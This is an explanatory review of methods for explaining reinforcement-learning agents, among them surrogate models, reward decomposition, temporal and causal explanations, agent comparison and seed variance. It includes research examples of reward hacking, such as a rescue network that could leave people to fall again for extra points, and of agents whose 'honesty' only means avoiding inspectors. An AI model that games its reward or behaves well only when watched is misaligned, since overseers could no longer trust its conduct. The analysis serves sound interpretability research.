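Stenseke ran the simulation ten times for 1,000 days with each of several rewards. The mean death rate was 3.04 when agents learned from a selfish reward, 2.45 when they didn't learn, 2.22 when they learned from other agents' praise and blame, and 1.84 when the reward combined selfish and selfless aims. Praise helped only a little, partly because it encouraged reckless rescues and giving away food. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same kind of reward. Copying barely changed the death rate under the combined reward (1.80) but raised it to 4.08 under the selfish reward.

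For rescues, gifts and answers about food, these scores are part of the policy itself, so nobody has to check whether they describe it accurately. But the simplicity comes from the world, where each kind of situation involves only one virtue, so an agent never has to choose between, for example, honesty and generosity. Stenseke acknowledges this, and also that a large enough network could be as impenetrable as a human brain.

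### Fitting a surrogate to five investors

Maree and Omlin built investors' preferences into their agents, but they still needed a surrogate because those preferences did not account for the fall in risk as customers aged. Each month from 1994 to 2021, the five agents divided a sum between savings, property, stocks, luxury goods and extra mortgage repayments. All five were rewarded for the monthly return and differed only in their priors. The extraverted agent put everything into stocks throughout, while the conscientious one bought property and later paid off the mortgage.

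The surrogate was a Markov model, which describes a process that moves between a limited number of situations, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. Building it took four steps:

1. Sort the situations into bins. One market indicator got three bins (oversold, overbought or inconclusive), another got two (buy or sell), and the age of the portfolio got 28, one per year. That makes 3 × 2 × 28 = 168 possible situations, of which 102 occurred. The share of money going into each kind of asset got five bins.
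2. Estimate the transition probabilities, that is, how often each situation led to each of the others.
3. Estimate the emission probabilities, that is, how often the agent took each action in each situation.
4. Start the model in the first month's situation and let it generate the later situations and actions by itself.

The models closely reproduced the agents' investments, with some uncertainty around the months when an agent changed its mix. Maree and Omlin varied the number and size of the bins and found that portfolio age mattered most. They took this as a reason to trust the agents in market conditions new to the agents.

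Only the emission probabilities describe the agents. The transition probabilities should be the same for all five, because their purchases did not affect prices or the calendar and they all experienced the same 28 years. The transition probabilities are also based on little data, with 336 months spread over 102 situations, or about three months per situation. This is consistent with the published diagram, where many of the probabilities are one third or two thirds.

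A bigger problem with the finding about age is that each portfolio age coincided with only one calendar year. The agents always met the crash of 2008 with a portfolio about halfway through its life. A model with a separate bin for each year can therefore attribute to age whatever the agents did in response to that year's market. To separate the effects of age and market, a researcher could give the trained networks the market indicators of 2008 with the portfolio age of 1995 and see whether they invest as they did in 1995 or in 2008. This would take little work because the networks accept any combination of inputs.

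Maree and Omlin judged the match by eye, from plots of the agents' actions next to the models' predictions. They gave no score, and they checked the models on the same months they had used to build them. The rule "always buy stocks" would match the extraverted agent equally well, so the model's match there is no achievement. For the other agents, the match shows that a model can reproduce the history it was built from. It is an open question whether the models would also predict the agents' choices in a different market.

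### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches what the agent does. The simplest measure is the share of situations in which the two choose the same action:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of situations with the same choice}}{\text{number of situations tested}}$$

This measure can go badly wrong when the interesting act is rare. Take the two guards again, and three candidate surrogates. One always refuses, one accepts any bribe with a probability of 5%, and one accepts bribes above 95 credits. The expected agreement on 100 new offers of the same sizes is:

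| Surrogate | Random guard | Selective guard |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 95% | 95% |
| Accepts 5% at random | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Accepts above 95 credits | 90.5% | 100% |

A surrogate that never takes a bribe scores 95% agreement with each guard, although it misses every corrupt act. A surrogate that accepts 5% of bribes at random copies the random guard's policy exactly, yet it scores lower because the two usually accept different bribes.

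Reporting agreement separately for the acts that matter would help, because a surrogate that always refuses predicts every refusal correctly but misses every acceptance. Comparing probabilities instead of single choices would also help, and is possible whenever the network outputs them. The surrogate that accepts 5% of bribes at random has exactly the same probabilities as the random guard. Its probabilities differ from the selective guard's by 95 percentage points on each of the five largest bribes and by 5 points on each of the rest, an average gap of 9.5 points.

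A fidelity score also depends on where the test situations come from. A detailed surrogate can score well by memorising the situations used to fit it, so researchers should keep some situations out of the fitting and test on those. If the surrogate will act by itself, small errors add up. With 99% agreement at each step and independent errors, the chance of no disagreement in 100 steps is 37%. After one wrong step, the surrogate may be in a situation that the network never visited, where nobody has compared the two. A common fix is to let the surrogate act, record what the network would have done in each situation that comes up, and refit the surrogate with those records.

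A readable model can match the network's choices in every ordinary situation and still be wrong about what drives them. If everyone who offers more than 95 credits, and no one else, wears a fur coat, the rules "accept from people in fur coats" and "accept above 95 credits" fit the selective guard equally well. We can only tell the rules apart by testing unusual travellers, such as one who offers more than 95 credits but wears a cheap jacket. Ghasemi and Crowley's proposal to change an agent's partners and incentives is a wider version of this test.

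### Trees, state machines and prototypes

Another kind of surrogate, the decision tree, applies a series of tests to the situation, each comparing one feature with a cutoff, until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) describes a tree policy as one that assigns every state to a leaf, which determines the action. The selective guard's policy needs only one test, whether the bribe is worth more than 95 credits. Trees grow quickly, though, and one that applies up to 20 tests to a situation can have more than a million leaves. A person could follow any single path through such a tree but couldn't take in the whole strategy.

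Some researchers train readable rules from the start instead of a network. In one design, each action has its own set of if–then rules, whose weighted outputs add up to an estimate of the action's Q-value. The rules are the policy, so they don't need to be checked for fidelity to a network, though the agent may perform worse in complicated worlds.

A finite-state machine suits strategies that depend on the past. It has a small number of internal states and moves between them according to what happens. For example, a player in the prisoner's dilemma might forgive its partner's first defection but retaliate permanently after the second. A machine needs three states for this strategy: no defections, one defection, and two or more. A table covering the last five rounds can't express it, because the first defection may have happened before those rounds.

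*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes something similar, an abstracted policy graph, which groups an agent's situations into a few abstract states and shows how likely the agent is to move from each to the others. A reader can then see what will probably follow a single decision. For the guard, such a graph might show that accepting a bribe usually leads to a well-fed family and occasionally to arrest. It would not show how much each prospect contributed to the choice, but methods such as reward decomposition can.

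Designers combine prototypes, which are simple agents with known tendencies, into a more complicated agent. For example, Maree mixes the grid agent that avoids left turns with an efficient one, whose prior is 10% left turns, 80% straight on and 10% right turns. An equal mix of the two priors is 5% left, 60% straight on and 35% right. The weights in the mix can change over time, so that the agent drives safely in the rush hour and efficiently otherwise.

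Maree combined the five investors in the same way to suit the personalities of four real bank customers. The mixed strategies ended with 21 to 24 million Norwegian kroner, compared with 27.7 million for buying only stocks. A customer might be told that their portfolio is 60% conscientious, which is easy to understand but only as informative as the prototype investor behind it. The conscientious investor begins with property and ends with mortgage repayments, so the same 60% refers to different investments in 1995 and 2015.

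## Explaining why an agent made a particular choice

Suppose a border guard accepts a bribe because its Q-value is 5 for accepting and 4 for refusing. These totals determine the choice but barely explain it, because they could come from a large bribe and a heavy fine, or from a small bribe and no fine. To explain the choice, a researcher has to break the totals down into their parts.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

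The reward for a complex task is often a sum of several parts, but a standard agent learns only from the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained agents that keep the parts separate. If $R_c$ is the part of the reward for category $c$, the Q-value splits in the same way:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

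The agent still picks the action with the highest total. Suppose that the guard's designers reward it for salary (including bribes), honesty and its family's welfare, and that its Q-values are:

| | Salary | Honesty | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 6 | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Refuse** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Difference** | +4 | −4 | +1 | +1 |

The bottom row gives the advantages and disadvantages of accepting. This row has only three parts, but one with ten or more may be too long to read whole, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. They add advantages, starting with the largest, until the sum exceeds the total disadvantage. Here salary contributes 4, which only equals the 4 points lost on honesty. Adding the family's point brings the sum to 5, so the explanation for accepting must include both salary and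 family.

If the loss in honesty had been 3.9 points instead of 4, salary alone would have been enough. A tiny change in a Q-value can therefore remove a reason from the explanation without changing the choice. The method also searches for a set of disadvantages that makes every listed advantage necessary. These disadvantages must add up to more than the total of the listed advantages without the smallest one. Here they would have to exceed 4, but the loss in honesty is exactly 4, so no such set exists.

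The parts are only informative if the agent learns them consistently. After each step, the algorithm updates every part as follows:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $a^+$ is the next action with the highest *total* Q-value, and every part uses it. An older method used a separate next action for each part, the one with the highest Q-value for that part alone. The guard's salary part would then be calculated as if the guard took every later bribe, and the honesty part as if the guard refused them all, although no guard could do both.

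Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the consequences in a small grid world. An agent trained by the older method stood directly below a treasure. Instead of taking it, which would have ended the game, the agent pushed against a wall until time ran out. It did this because one part of its Q-value predicted that it would still collect the treasure, and another part predicted that it would still collect gold elsewhere.

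Decomposition can also reveal that an agent does the right thing for an unexpected reason. In a spacecraft-landing game, an agent earned 100 points for a safe landing and lost 100 for a crash. It also received shaping rewards, extra points to guide learning, for things such as slowing down and approaching the landing pad. The agent learned to land consistently, but near the ground its decisions to fire the engine depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing.

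### What the labels measure

The main objection to this method is that the parts of the reward may be misnamed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes the designer of the explanation splitting the reward into meaningful terms before the agent starts learning. Nothing in training checks that these terms match their names. If the guard loses honesty points only when an inspector records a bribe, the chart will still show −4 under "honesty", although the guard has learned only to avoid inspectors. Similarly, Tennant and colleagues gave their agents a kindness reward for cooperating, whether or not it helped anyone.

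The designer also decides how many parts there are. If salary and family were a single part called "income", that part would have an advantage of 5 and explain the bribe by itself. The guard would then look greedy instead of like a worried parent, even though its policy and total Q-values would be the same.

But labels don't affect the arithmetic. If the Q-values are accurate, the differences correctly identify which parts of the reward tipped the choice. Without the family part, for example, accepting and refusing would tie at 2 points each. Researchers can also find out what a part measures by reading the code that awards it, or by offering the guard the same bribe with and without an inspector. If the honesty penalty disappears when the inspector leaves, the part measures detection. That test identifies a cause of the choice, but it doesn't settle whether such a cause can be a moral reason.

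A language model trained on human feedback poses a different problem because its reward model usually gives a single score with no named parts. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains an answer by finding the human comparisons in the training data that most resemble it. For example, a refusal to help with fraud might resemble several comparisons in which people preferred a refusal. If even the most similar comparison is very different from the answer, the explanation may be inaccurate. The method also assumes that the model gave the answer because the reward model rates it highly, which is doubtful when the same answer could have come from pretraining or from training on example answers.

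### When the agent expects the outcomes

Even a well-chosen label can fail to show *when* a reward or penalty is due. Ignoring discounting, an honesty value of −4 could represent an immediate fine of 4 points or a 40% chance of losing 10 points at a later inspection. The chart would be the same for a guard in either situation.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time instead. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are:

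| | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up (treasure)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| **Down (coins)** | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner. Towers and colleagues obtained such a breakdown from a neural network by giving it a separate output for each of the next several steps and one more for everything later. They retrained Atari-playing agents to predict 40 steps ahead, with little effect on the agents' scores.

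People may find it easier to think about events than about points. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predicted the probability of particular events at each future step. Their simulated taxi had to collect a passenger and reach a destination without running out of fuel, in traffic that blocked one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and arrive at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and collect the passenger at step 18 or later. The comparison showed that the policy had a threshold between 9 and 10 units of fuel, which nobody had programmed.

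The method also predicts what would follow an action the agent rejected, so a user can compare the two futures. The average prediction errors were very small, but the largest error in an event's predicted probability was 12 to 28 percentage points for actions the policy chose, and as much as 78 points for actions it didn't choose.

### Why not the other action?

People often ask why an agent did one thing instead of another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) answers such questions with an action influence model, a diagram of causes and effects in which each arrow is labelled with an action. The designers draw the arrows by hand, and during training a statistical model estimates the size of each effect from the agent's experience.

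One test of the method used an agent playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the rewards, estimates the conditions under which the barracks would have been the better choice, and reports how the actual conditions differed. The agent had one supply depot and would have needed three for the barracks to be the better choice, so the program answers that the agent built a depot to have more of them, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. To keep answers short, the program gives only the first and last links of the chain.

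For the guard, the arrows might run from accepting a bribe to savings, from savings to food, and from food to the family's health. The answer to "Why didn't it refuse?" could then be that the guard had 5 credits in savings and would have refused with 20.

An answer like this can only include what the designers put in the diagram. If they left out the inspector, no answer will include the inspector, even if the guard's network responds only to the inspector. The model describes how actions affect the world and leaves out the network's internal workings, so it may give a good reason for the action that played no part in the choice. One check is whether the model can predict the agent's next action. With the simplest statistical method, it did so 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% for a simulated two-legged walker.

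### An agent that stores its reasons

An alternative is to build an agent that uses explicit reasons to decide what to do. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, describes such a reason-based moral agent. Its job is to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand in its way, and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent stores rules that lead from facts to obligations:

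- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

These rules apply by default unless a higher-priority rule overrides them. When the agent can't meet both obligations, it follows the higher-ranked one. If rescue has priority, the agent may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. Dargasz considers this arguably justified.

The agent learns the rules from a moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in the system. If the agent passes a drowning person and carries on with its delivery, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the agent adds the corresponding rule. In the experiments, a program acted as the judge, so the agent learned the verdicts Dargasz had written into it.

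Other components turn the obligations into movement. A filter can block any step that would push someone off the bridge, while a neural network learns how to carry out a rescue. If a user asks why the agent abandoned its delivery, the stored rule is the true answer because the agent used it in making the decision, whereas a surrogate model would have to reconstruct the reason afterwards. The rule doesn't explain how the network carries out the rescue, though, so the agent could still satisfy the wording of an obligation without fulfilling its purpose.

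Suppose the designers train the rescue network with one point for each person it pulls out of the water. It could learn to leave people on the slippery edge of the bridge, where they soon fall in again and it can earn another point. Every rescue would fulfil the obligation, and the agent's record would show the same legitimate reason each time, that someone was in the water. Dargasz lists translating obligations into suitable rewards as one of the problems for future work.

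### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can be accurate and still not help the reader. Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people, who watched clips of the StarCraft II agent and then predicted its next action eight times. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1. The average score was 10.90 out of 16 with causal explanations and 8.53 with no explanation. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing useful from the clips. The causal explanations improved prediction but had no significant effect on trust in the agent.

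Reward decomposition had more mixed results in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, predicted which of four targets an agent would attack in each of 14 situations. After each prediction, depending on their group, they saw a chart of the decomposed Q-values, maps of what the agent was responding to, both, or neither. People who saw the charts described the agent better afterwards. But their predictions didn't steadily improve, and in three situations the people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. Some participants complained of having too much to take in.

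The charts revealed one fault that could not be seen in the agent's behavior. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even when it attacked an enemy. During training it had sometimes hit its own side through random exploration, and its Q-values still allowed for such accidents after exploration had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen the charts.

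People may do better when they have to diagnose a specific failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people a simulated robot failing to make coffee after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Some participants also saw generated pictures of surroundings in which the robot would have acted correctly. This group identified the cause in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for the others. The task suited the method, since the pictures showed the kitchen roughly as it was before the change.

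Working out what an agent is trying to achieve seems to be harder. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation:

| Explanation | Correct answers |
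|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that mattered | 22.5% |

Participants would have identified the agent's goal 25% of the time by guessing. The expected rewards helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, which was the only one with negative rewards. Participants identified that goal half the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three. They were often overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how well they thought they understood an explanation.

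*ACTER* (2024) found a similar gap between people's opinions of explanations and their performance. One group of participants learned which earlier action a simulated car should have changed to avoid a crash, and what it should have done instead. A second group learned only which action to change. The first group rated its explanations higher on every measure, but later picked the right correction in 42.6% of new cases, compared with 42.2% for the second.

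Explaining one choice at a time may also be the wrong approach for some users. In a pilot survey of 82 people, reported in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) let users search for clips of an agent by specifying how each clip should begin and end, which helped people with some knowledge of AI to find faults. With a system like this, a user could search the guard's shifts for bribes it accepted in front of an inspector and for bribes it accepted alone. If the user found none of the first kind and dozens of the second, they would have good evidence that the guard's honesty depends on whether an inspector is present.

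## Comparing agents across reward settings and repeated runs

Suppose one border guard takes bribes and another refuses them. They may have had different rewards, one may have learned the job badly, or the difference may be due to chance. Comparing the two guards situation by situation helps to separate the first two possibilities, but ruling out chance requires more guards.

### Finding where two agents disagree

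Two agents may make thousands of identical choices, so Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look only at situations in which the agents would act differently. Their procedure builds on earlier work by Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir:

1. Let agent A act, and at each step check what agent B would do in the same situation.
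2. When the choices differ, save the situation. Let A continue for $k$ steps, then rewind and let B continue for $k$ steps from the same point.
3. Record where each agent ended up.
4. Rewind again, and let A carry on until the next disagreement.

The list contains only situations that A reaches, so swapping the agents can produce a different list. If guard A never runs out of savings, the comparison won't show what guard B does when it runs out.

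Some disagreements come from preference and others from ability. Two good drivers may disagree about overtaking because one cares more about speed and the other about safety, while a learner may disagree with both because of a misjudgement. Gajcin and colleagues count a disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

- The agents are confident in their choices, with an average confidence above about 0.8.
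- They value the situation alike, with a gap below about 0.1.
- After $k$ steps, they value their own outcomes alike, again with a gap below about 0.1.

An agent's confidence is the share that its best action $a^*$ receives when a softmax function turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{e^{Q(s,a^*)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

The value of a situation is the agent's highest Q-value there, after rescaling all its Q-values to lie between 0 and 1.

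For example, imagine a family guard, whose reward gives most weight to its family's welfare, and an honest guard, whose reward gives most weight to honesty. A half-trained guard has the same reward as the family guard but a tenth of the training. Q-values range from 0 to 12 for the family guard and the half-trained guard, and from 0 to 10 for the honest guard. A traveller offers each of them a bribe:

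| | Family guard | Honest guard | Half-trained guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of accepting | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Q-value of refusing | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rescaled value of the situation | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Rescaled value of own outcome, ten travellers later | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The family guard accepts the bribe and the honest guard refuses it. Both are confident, and the gaps between their values are 0.05 and 0.04, so their preferences differ. The half-trained guard also refuses, with equal confidence, and the value it assigns to the situation is within 0.1 of the family guard's. But it values its outcome at only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for the family guard, so its refusal probably reflects a lack of ability.

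A disagreement can also fail the test because the agents are nearly indifferent between the actions. Two thermostats in a room at exactly 70°F may disagree about heating even though both actions have the same Q-value. Each thermostat's confidence is then 0.5, well below the threshold. However, the condition uses the average of the two confidences, so a disagreement can pass even if one agent is close to indifferent. For example, confidences of 0.98 and 0.65 average 0.815, which is high enough.

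### Merging in front or behind

Gajcin and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that has to move from the middle lane into the right-hand lane, where another car is driving at a steady speed. At each step the agent can change its speed by 10%, steer three degrees to either side or do nothing. It gets 1,000 points for merging safely and loses 1,000 for a crash and 10 for leaving the road.

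There are also smaller rewards at every step. They depend on five quantities between 0 and 1, with weights of 5 for distance from the target lane, 10 for closeness to the other car, 20 for departing from the initial speed, 50 for departing from the initial heading, and 0 to 4 for progress along the road. (The first four are presumably penalties, although the published formula gives all five the same sign.)

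With no weight on progress, a cautious agent learned to slow down and merge behind the other car. At each higher weight, the team trained two agents for 100,000 steps and a third for only 10,000, which was too few to learn the task. They then compared the first agent at each weight with the others over 1,000 episodes, following each disagreement for up to ten steps. The table gives the number of disagreements, with those of preference in brackets:

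| Weight on progress | With the cautious agent | With a second agent trained on the same reward | With the barely trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 (0) | 2,910 (0) | 2,691 (0) |
| 2 | 2,779 (182) | 2,000 (0) | 2,001 (0) |
| 3 | 2,464 (216) | 1,843 (0) | 2,006 (0) |
| 4 | 2,756 (927) | 2,000 (0) | 3,000 (0) |

The agents' driving supports the numbers in brackets. The agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the cautious agent did, while those with higher weights sped up and merged in front. But the number of preference disagreements is a poor measure of how much two strategies differ, since it rose from 182 to 927 among agents that all merged in front.

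To explain a difference in preference, Gajcin and colleagues compare the agents' outcomes feature by feature and list the features that differ significantly. In this case, the cautious agent preferred states with smaller x, y, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. A reader still has to work out that a smaller y puts the agent further back on the road, and that it is therefore letting the other car go first.

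### Comparing values learned under different rewards

The method's weak point is that it compares Q-values from agents with different rewards. Gajcin and colleagues rescale each agent's Q-values to lie between 0 and 1, but they don't specify which Q-values become 0 and 1. If these are the agent's lowest and highest Q-values across all situations and actions, a reward that never affects the agent's behavior can change the result.

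Suppose the honest guard's designers give it a gun and penalise it heavily for shooting travellers, so that shooting has a Q-value of −90. The guard never shoots, and its other Q-values stay the same. But its scale now runs from −90 to 10, which raises the value of the bribe situation from 0.70 to 0.97. Its gap with the family guard's value grows from 0.05 to 0.22, and the disagreement no longer counts as one of preference.

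Giving guns to the family guard and the half-trained guard has the opposite effect. Their scales then span 102 points, so the 4.8-point difference between their outcomes becomes a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.40, which is small enough for the half-trained guard's error to be mistaken for a preference.

The driving agents may have avoided this problem because they had the same large rewards for merging and crashing. If these rewards set the ends of the scale, a gap of 0.1 is about 200 points, while ten steps of progress earn at most 40. In that case, the two value conditions mainly test whether both agents expect to merge safely, which is a reasonable test of ability.

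Agents with different moral rewards may have no such common standard. The deontological agent of Tennant and colleagues can always avoid its only penalty, so its best Q-value in every situation is 0, which is also the top of its scale. It would therefore value every situation at 1, even when its partner exploits it in every round.

Confidence also depends on the scale of the reward. It has to use the original Q-values, because if they were rescaled to between 0 and 1, confidence with five actions couldn't exceed $e/(e+4)$, or about 0.40, and no disagreement would pass the threshold. But dividing all the honest guard's rewards by 10 would lower its confidence from 0.98 to 0.60 without changing its choices. The two guards' average confidence would then be 0.79, just below the threshold.

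Q-values are also only predictions, and a badly trained agent's can be too high. If the half-trained guard has not yet learned that hungry relatives fall ill, it might value its own poor outcome at 0.78 and pass the test.

A simpler check of ability does without Q-values. A researcher can run each agent for the same number of shifts and score its conduct under both rewards, perhaps with these results:

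| | Points under the family guard's reward | Points under the honest guard's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Family guard | 90 | 40 |
| Honest guard | 60 | 85 |
| Half-trained guard | 50 | 35 |

Each column uses a single reward, so no rescaling is necessary. The family guard and the honest guard each do best under their own reward, as expected if they differ in preference. The half-trained guard does worse than the family guard under both rewards. This check can't classify a single disagreement, but it would identify a half-trained guard that the other test had misclassified because of its optimistic Q-values.

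### When contrasts help people

A contrastive explanation describes one agent by how it differs from another. People often explain things this way, and it can save words when two agents mostly agree. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such explanations also help people predict what an agent will do.

Participants used a decision tree to predict an agent's next move in a maze. A complete tree showed the agent's move in every position. A contrastive tree showed only the moves that differed from those of Alice, an imaginary player whose strategy the participants had memorised. Alice goes up if her vertical position is below 10, goes down otherwise, and stays put if something blocks her way. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten. Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed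 the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with such diagrams.

Participants answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large, and when only the contrastive tree was large. When the contrastive tree was the smaller of the two, speed did not differ significantly. Participants also found complete trees easier to use when those trees were small. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

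Contrastive trees never did significantly better, perhaps because people had to keep Alice's strategy in mind while reading them. Such trees might do better with more complicated agents, since Narayanan and colleagues only used complete trees that fitted on a screen.

Contrasts seem more useful for choosing between agents. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Amitai and Amir in which people picked the better of two agents more successfully from a summary of the agents' disagreements than from a separate summary of each. A developer checking what a new reward has changed has a similar task. Someone working alongside the new agent is probably better off with a complete description.

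### Why runs with the same reward differ

In the driving experiment, two agents with a weight of 1 on progress disagreed with each other 2,910 times. That is almost twice as often as one of them disagreed with the cautious agent, which had a different reward. A count of disagreements between agents with different rewards therefore means little without a count for agents with the same reward. Gajcin and colleagues compared only one agent at each weight with the cautious agent. The agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car and the agent with a weight of 2 merged in front, but agents from further training runs might have behaved differently.

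Researchers usually repeat a run with a different seed, which can change a neural network's starting weights, the order of its training data and its random moves. How much the seed affects the results depends partly on the exploration schedule. When Tennant and colleagues kept the rate of random moves at a constant 5%, the results for pairs of equality agents were as unpredictable as those for pairs of utilitarian agents.

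Ties in the reward also cause variation, as with the deontological agent when its partner always defects. Longer training doesn't remove these ties, but a researcher can spot them by looking for equal Q-values.

An agent may also not have finished learning when a run ends. When Tennant and colleagues paired their equality agent with a utilitarian agent in the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian agent was always cooperating by the end. The equality agent would have earned more by cooperating too (1 point per round instead of 0.4), but it sometimes defected. To find out why, the team examined the last 20 moves of each of 100 runs. In nine runs the agent defected every time, and in eleven it alternated between cooperating and defecting.

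In the final round alone, about half of the alternating agents would be defecting. Adding the nine constant defectors gives 14 or 15 defections in 100 runs, close to the 15–20% that the team reported for the equality agent's cooperative partners in general. A single round is therefore a poor guide to how many agents have learned to exploit their partner, because about half of the alternating agents would look like cooperators.

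Tennant and colleagues found that the Q-values were still changing in some runs after 10,000 rounds. When they extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent learned to cooperate in all 100 runs. The slow start probably comes from its reward. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, the agent's average gain from cooperating in a given round is

$$[p + 0.4(1-p)] - [0.4p + (1-p)] = 0.6\,(2p - 1)$$

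which is zero while the partner moves at random. By the time the partner cooperates in three rounds out of four, the gain is still only 0.3 points, and the agent is making fewer and fewer random moves that could reveal it.

However, the agents also explored more in the longer runs. The exploration rate again fell from 100% to zero over the whole run, so each agent made about 25,000 random moves instead of 5,000. The defecting agents might not have changed if they had continued for another 40,000 rounds without exploring.

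### How many runs are enough

Suppose that researchers train five guards on a new reward and all five turn out to be honest. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing a corrupt guard, the chance of getting five honest ones is $(1-p)^5$. With $p$ at 45%, this chance is still about 5%. Five clean runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 45%. The upper limit after $n$ clean runs is

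$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large:

| Runs, all without a corrupt guard | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

The researchers would need 299 clean runs to show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of runs produce a corrupt guard. Five clean runs are too few to exclude a rate of 45%, but that doesn't mean such a rate is likely.

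Comparing two rewards also takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose that four out of five guards trained on an old reward are corrupt, and none of the five trained on a new one. If the reward made no difference, the chance that all four corrupt guards would have the same reward is

$$2 \times \binom{5}{4} \Big/ \binom{10}{4} = \frac{10}{210} \approx 5\%$$

With three corrupt guards instead of four, the chance is 17%. With only three runs of each reward, even the clearest possible result (three corrupt guards against none) has a 10% chance of arising by luck. There is also a 10% chance that, by luck, all three runs of one reward will score higher than all three runs of another, or all three will score lower.

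Researchers often train a language model only three times in each setting. They can draw conclusions from three runs only if the difference between settings is much larger than the usual spread between runs, or if they make assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

### More questions or more runs

Putting 10,000 questions to a single model doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, though it usually takes much less compute than training another model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes between a training seed, which produces a different model, and an evaluation seed, which only produces different answers from the same model. Models trained by one method with three different training seeds scored 75%, 31% and 69% on a mathematics test. Repeating the test on the first model would have measured its score more precisely, but wouldn't have shown that another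 run might score 31%.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, give a formula that explains why. They were studying methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. These methods have random steps of their own, and researchers commonly repeat them many times on a single model. The same reasoning applies to test questions. If researchers train $I$ models and put $J$ questions to each, the variance of the average score is

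$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{J}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' true scores, and $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ is the standard deviation of the result on a single question. Adding questions reduces only the second term, while adding runs reduces both.

Suppose that models' honesty scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If a model answers honestly about half the time, the standard deviation for a single question is 50 points. The standard error of the average score is then:

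| Runs | Questions per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.9 |

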